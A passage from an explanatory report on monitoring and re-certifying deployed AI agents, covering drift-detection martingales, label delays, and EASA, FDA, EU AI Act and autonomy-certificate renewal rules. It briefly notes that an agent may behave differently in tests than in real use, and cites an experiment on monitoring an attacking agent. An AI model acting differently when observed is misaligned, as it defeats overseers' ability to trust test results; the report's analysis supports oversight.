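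For example, a rule could triple the stake when p is at most 0.1 and multiply it by 7/9 otherwise. This rule is fair because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. The table shows six invented bookings after an airline changes its website.

| Booking | p | Multiplier | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 7/9 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 7/9 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 3 | 5.44 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 3 | 16.3 |
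| 6 | 0.02 | 3 | 49 |

The sixth booking raises the stake above 20 and triggers the alarm. If the cases were exchangeable, the chance of the stake ever passing 20 would have been at most 5%.

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any fair rule, but the speed of detection depends on how well the rule suits the change. Suppose that p is at most 0.1 in 15% of new cases instead of the expected 10%. The cases are no longer exchangeable, yet the rule in the table loses money because its bets are too large for such a small change. A rule that makes smaller bets, with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.944, would reach 20 after about 245 cases. Practical versions use earlier values of p to adjust the rule as they go.

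A monitor can also miss a slow drift because it adds each new case to the pool it uses for comparison. After 200 bookings on the old website and 200 on the new one, half of the pool comes from the new site, so its pages no longer look unusual. If the alarm has not sounded by then, it may never sound, even though the conditions still differ from the certified ones.

### Alarms for change and alarms for failure

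A martingale that uses page scores would also raise an alarm if an airline merely changed its colours. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that a useful monitor should ignore shifts that do no harm. They test whether the failure rate in use exceeds the tested rate by more than a tolerance that the operator chooses. The alarm sounds when

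lower bound on failure rate in use > upper bound on failure rate in testing + tolerance

The lower bound on the failure rate is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after each case. If the tests put the failure rate at no more than 1% and the tolerance is half a percentage point, the operator raises an alarm only once the data rule out every rate up to 1.5%. A new colour scheme that causes no mistakes should therefore not trigger an alarm.

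Setting the tolerance means judging how much harm is acceptable, which can't be determined statistically. The average can also hide a growing problem in a small group, as it did with cancelled flights before the strike.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) take a middle course in *WATCH*, which introduces *weighted* conformal test martingales. They reweight the earlier cases to match the new mix of inputs, much as in conformal prediction under covariate shift, and then bet that the new cases will not fit the reweighted data. A mild change in the mix does not make the stake grow, because the weights correct for it. The stake grows if the right answers have changed or if the new inputs are too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work. A second martingale that uses only the inputs helps an operator tell these two causes apart and choose between collecting new labels and keeping the agent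 away from the new inputs.

Any monitor for rising failure rates needs labels, which means someone has to establish what the right response was. For example, an unannounced cut in the spending limit would not show up in the inputs.

### What happens before the alarm

Labels often arrive late. A traveller may find out about a lost refund only when the accounts department rejects an expense claim a month later. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to work when labels are delayed or available for only some cases, but it can't raise an alarm about cases whose outcomes are still unknown. Complaints arrive sooner than audits, but they are a biased sample, because many travellers never learn that a refund was available.

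Priye and colleagues measured how slow detection can be. Their monitor had labels for 5% of the traffic, tracked two signals at 40 checkpoints, and divided the permitted false-alarm rate among them. When simulated concept shift turned 2.5% of the confident, correct answers into errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

The shortage of labels explains much of this. The paper doesn't define a probe, but if each one is a request, 2,000 probes include about 100 labeled requests, and the shift adds at most two or three errors among them. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. A sequential test might use the labels more efficiently than the divided tests did, but it could not make up for having so few.

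A guarantee can still hold after a missed change of 2.5%. A system that was right in 95% of the cases where it acted would still be right in about 92.6%, above the 90% standard in that study. But for an agent with a certified failure rate of 1%, the same change would raise failures to more than three times the permitted rate.

The harm done before an alarm depends on how many cases the agent handles while the evidence builds up. Suppose the booking agent handles 400 bookings a day and an employee checks a random 5% of them. Even if a fresh bet starts on the first day of the strike, collecting 1,200 labels takes 60 days. By then the agent will have made about 490 mistakes in 24,000 bookings, and the strike will probably be over. If the labels arrive a month late, the agent will make about 250 more mistakes in another 12,000 bookings. Checking every booking immediately would cut the wait to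 three days and the mistakes to about 25, but at $5 of an employee's time per check, it would raise the daily cost from $100 to $2,000.

Choosing which cases to check can help more than checking many cases. Before the strike, about two bookings a day involved a cancelled flight, and the agent mishandled a fifth of them. If the company had checked all of these bookings and bet on them separately, it would have needed only about 15 labels to trigger the alarm. That could have happened roughly a week after approval, even without a strike. This again requires someone to have thought beforehand of cancelled flights as a group to check.

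Counting outcomes doesn't work for rare and severe failures, because several people could be injured in collisions like Cruise's in San Francisco before there were enough cases to count. Operators have to watch for earlier signs, such as misclassified minor collisions. They can also limit how many irreversible actions an agent takes before the results of earlier ones are known. If the booking agent may accept at most ten vouchers until someone has checked them, the company risks at most ten refunds, even if monitoring takes a long time to detect a problem.

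### Four rules for renewing an approval

After an alarm, someone still has to decide whether the system may keep running and who must review it again. The table compares four arrangements for making these decisions: one from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency; the *predetermined change control plan*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medical devices; the rule on "substantial modification" in the EU's AI Act; and the autonomy certificate proposed for AI agents.

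| Arrangement | What stays fixed | What people monitor | What triggers review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA framework | Trained model and declared operating conditions | Performance, data drift and incidents | An update to the model, or a deviation in service | Proposed |
| FDA change plan | Intended use, permitted changes and the tests for them | Results of each update, and performance in real use | A change outside the plan | In force |
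| EU AI Act | Intended purpose and the changes planned at the first assessment | Performance over the system's lifetime | An unplanned change to the system that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Law, but the duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| Autonomy certificate | Model, prompts, tools and environment | No monitoring set out | Any change to these | Academic proposal |

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that certified systems may not continue learning during operations. Under EASA's proposal, developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented process. Organisations would define measurable performance indicators, look for deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants how they will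 detect data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

Freezing a model has a statistical advantage because all the labels collected since approval describe one system. If failures rise, the cause must lie in the model's surroundings or its use. But a frozen model can't adapt to a new condition until a new version has gone through the change process.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that it wants periodic reassessments as well as those prompted by a change. A fixed schedule is a crude trigger for review, but it doesn't depend on an alarm or on anyone reporting a change.

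None of the aviation rules is final. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the agency has to work into aviation law. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal was due in 2026. EASA told Halldale that the second proposal would connect the general requirements to existing aviation regulations. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as still moving towards aviation-specific rules.

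The draft guidance covers more but has no legal force. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, explains that EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. The declared operating conditions therefore replace the line-by-line link between requirements and code that engineers expect of ordinary software. The draft also allows for "shadow operations", which gather data from real conditions, and for continuing risk assessment after a system enters service.

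The matching industry standard, ED-324, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. The page of the group writing it, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. Approvals of more independent systems may be much further away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that share decisions with people.

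### Changes approved in advance

The FDA's plans let a manufacturer change a device without returning to the regulator each time. Congress authorized the agency to approve these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Later changes that follow the plan need no new submission, but changes outside it may need a full review.

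Suppose a program finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models, as long as the program still finds 95% of fractures on a fresh test set. If drift monitoring shows that a hospital's new scanner causes the program to miss fractures, the manufacturer can respond within weeks. A version that diagnoses tumours would fall outside the plan because it changes the intended use.

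This arrangement works best for drift that engineers can predict, such as new scanners, but no one predicted the voucher page. Frequent updates also bring back the problem of repeated tests. Suppose every new version falls just short of the standard, and the acceptance test wrongly passes such a version 5% of the time. After 14 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. A sound plan has to divide the permitted chance of a wrongful pass among all the updates. It also needs new test cases, because developers who reuse the old ones gradually fit the model to them.

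The AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, if it is substantially modified. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented do not count. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

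These duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A substantial modification requires a change to the system itself, so the rule does not apply when an airline adds a voucher button or criminals learn a new trick. Such cases fall under the provider's separate duties to monitor performance and correct a system that no longer complies. Most systems already on the market when these duties start will come under them only after a significant change in design, which gives their owners a reason to leave an old system alone even as conditions around it change. A travel-booking agent would probably not count as high-risk in the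 first place.

### Certificates that lapse with their surroundings

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates that can become invalid when an agent's specifications or environment change, even if the model stays the same. To get a certificate, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent acts at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The body runs its own private tests before issuing the certificate. An agent that moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, for example, may need a new certificate because users and agents can divide the work in new ways there. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, although reviewers could speed it up for minor changes.

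A renewal might involve tests like those proposed. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it does not reach the required success rate, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The help it needed determines its level of autonomy. Placing an agent at the lowest level takes five rounds, so the proposal suggests starting near the expected level to save money.

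If applied literally, the rule could leave an agent uncertified most of the time. Suppose the booking agent depends on 12 tools and websites, each of which changes about once a month at random, and each change suspends the certificate for a five-day review. Even if reviews run in parallel, the certificate is valid only about 14% of the time. With one-day reviews, it is valid about 67% of the time. The developer can submit its own updates together, but it can't control when an airline changes its website. A workable rule would have to state which outside changes require a review, such as a new button on a page where a click spends money.

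The certificate also concerns how much an agent does without its user, so a valid one is weak evidence that the agent does it well. An agent certified to ask before consequential actions could still wrongly judge that pressing the voucher button is inconsequential. The proposal lists this kind of misjudgment as an open problem for agents at the second-highest level.

### Certifying a model or a combination

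The four arrangements also differ in what the approval covers. A certifier could assess a model once and let every customer rely on the result, which is attractive because almost all the agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues run on models from three families. European law partly follows this approach, since it places some duties on developers of general-purpose models regardless of which products use the model. The alternative is to certify each combination of model, permissions and setting.

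The second approach requires far more testing. Five models, four sets of permissions and ten settings make 200 combinations. Certifying a 1% limit takes about 300 failure-free cases per combination, or 60,000 in total, compared with 1,500 for the five models alone. If the certifier wants 95% confidence that all 200 claims are true together, each combination needs 826 failure-free cases, and the total rises to about 165,000.

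The evidence still favours combining approaches. Tests of the model alone would have missed the clinic bookings that depended on one line of a confirmation page and the bank's faulty setting for Vietnamese names. EASA starts from the same position, and suggests first asking applicants what the system is for, where the limits of its operating conditions lie and what nobody should use it for. According to mefby, the June draft excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that can do any job, because nobody can certify it at present.

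Certifiers can avoid much of the work of renewing approval by recording which parts of the combination each piece of evidence depends on. For example, if separate software caps the agent's payments, evidence that the cap works does not depend on the model. The table applies this to the booking agent.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | All test scores and the level of autonomy | The payment cap |
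| New tool that can make payments | Proof that its payments pass through the cap, and tests of how the agent uses it | The cap on existing payment routes |
| Use in another country | Test scores for the new mix of requests, and labels that reflect local rules | The payment cap, if the currency conversion is right |
| Lower spending limit | The setting of the cap, and labels for fares between the old and new limits | Labels for fares that call for the same answer under both limits |

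The more a safety case rests on enforced permissions, the less of it a change of model affects, so an agent with few permissions can keep more of its approval than one whose safety depends on its judgement. The payment cap would still not have protected the refund, because accepting the voucher involved no payment. For harms of that kind, the certifier has to test the combination.

### Whether approval should be continuous

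Under continuing certification, an operator would have to keep earning approval with data from real use. The case for this is strongest where systems and their surroundings change every few months, because a certificate is of little use once the model and websites it describes have changed. If an agent behaves differently in tests than in real use, the operator can discover this only by monitoring real use. Singh's experiment also suggests a security benefit, since continued monitoring and the power to revoke sharply reduced an attacker's violations.

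Faster updates can also improve safety. If every update needs a full review, a developer who finds a dangerous fault must either leave it in place during the review or withdraw the product. An update plan approved in advance lets the developer release the repair while the evidence for it is still recent.

The first objection is cost. In the example, randomly checking 5% of bookings costs about $36,500 a year for one agent and one failure rate. That is modest for a large company, but a small business needs just as many labels. An agent that handles 20 bookings a day would need 60 days to gather 1,200 labels even if someone checked every booking. Small operators would have to pool their data, which is valid only if their conditions are similar.

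A slow review keeps a good update from users. It also prolongs harm if the agent runs normally while people investigate an alarm, and they may take longer to reach a decision than the monitor took to detect the shift. An automatic restriction shortens the period of harm. When the stake reaches the alarm threshold of 20, the agent could lose its permission to buy until someone has reviewed the evidence, much as Waymo's recalls narrowed where its cars could drive. False alarms would then be more disruptive, so the operator has to consider the harm from an idle agent when setting the threshold.

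The hardest objection to answer is that monitoring and renewal depend on discretion. Someone has to decide which indicators count, how large a rise in failures is tolerable and whether an update is minor. In EASA's proposal, organisations define the indicators themselves. Faster review for minor updates, as in the autonomy scheme, depends on recognizing which ones are minor. Developers can misjudge a change in good faith, as Anthropic did when it dropped the impossible tasks from Claude Mythos 5's training. Regulators would also have discretion. According to mefby, EASA's draft would let a board at the agency approve a lower level of scrutiny, within limits, for a system that makes flying safer overall.

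A fixed certificate leaves less room for such judgements, but only because it doesn't account for the changes that call for them. These judgements do less damage if the parties make them before anyone knows the results, so the certificate can state the tolerance, the method of choosing cases to check, the alarm threshold and the permissions the agent loses when the alarm sounds. An outside auditor should draw the sample, because an operator who chooses which bookings to check can keep the stake low indefinitely by checking the easy ones.
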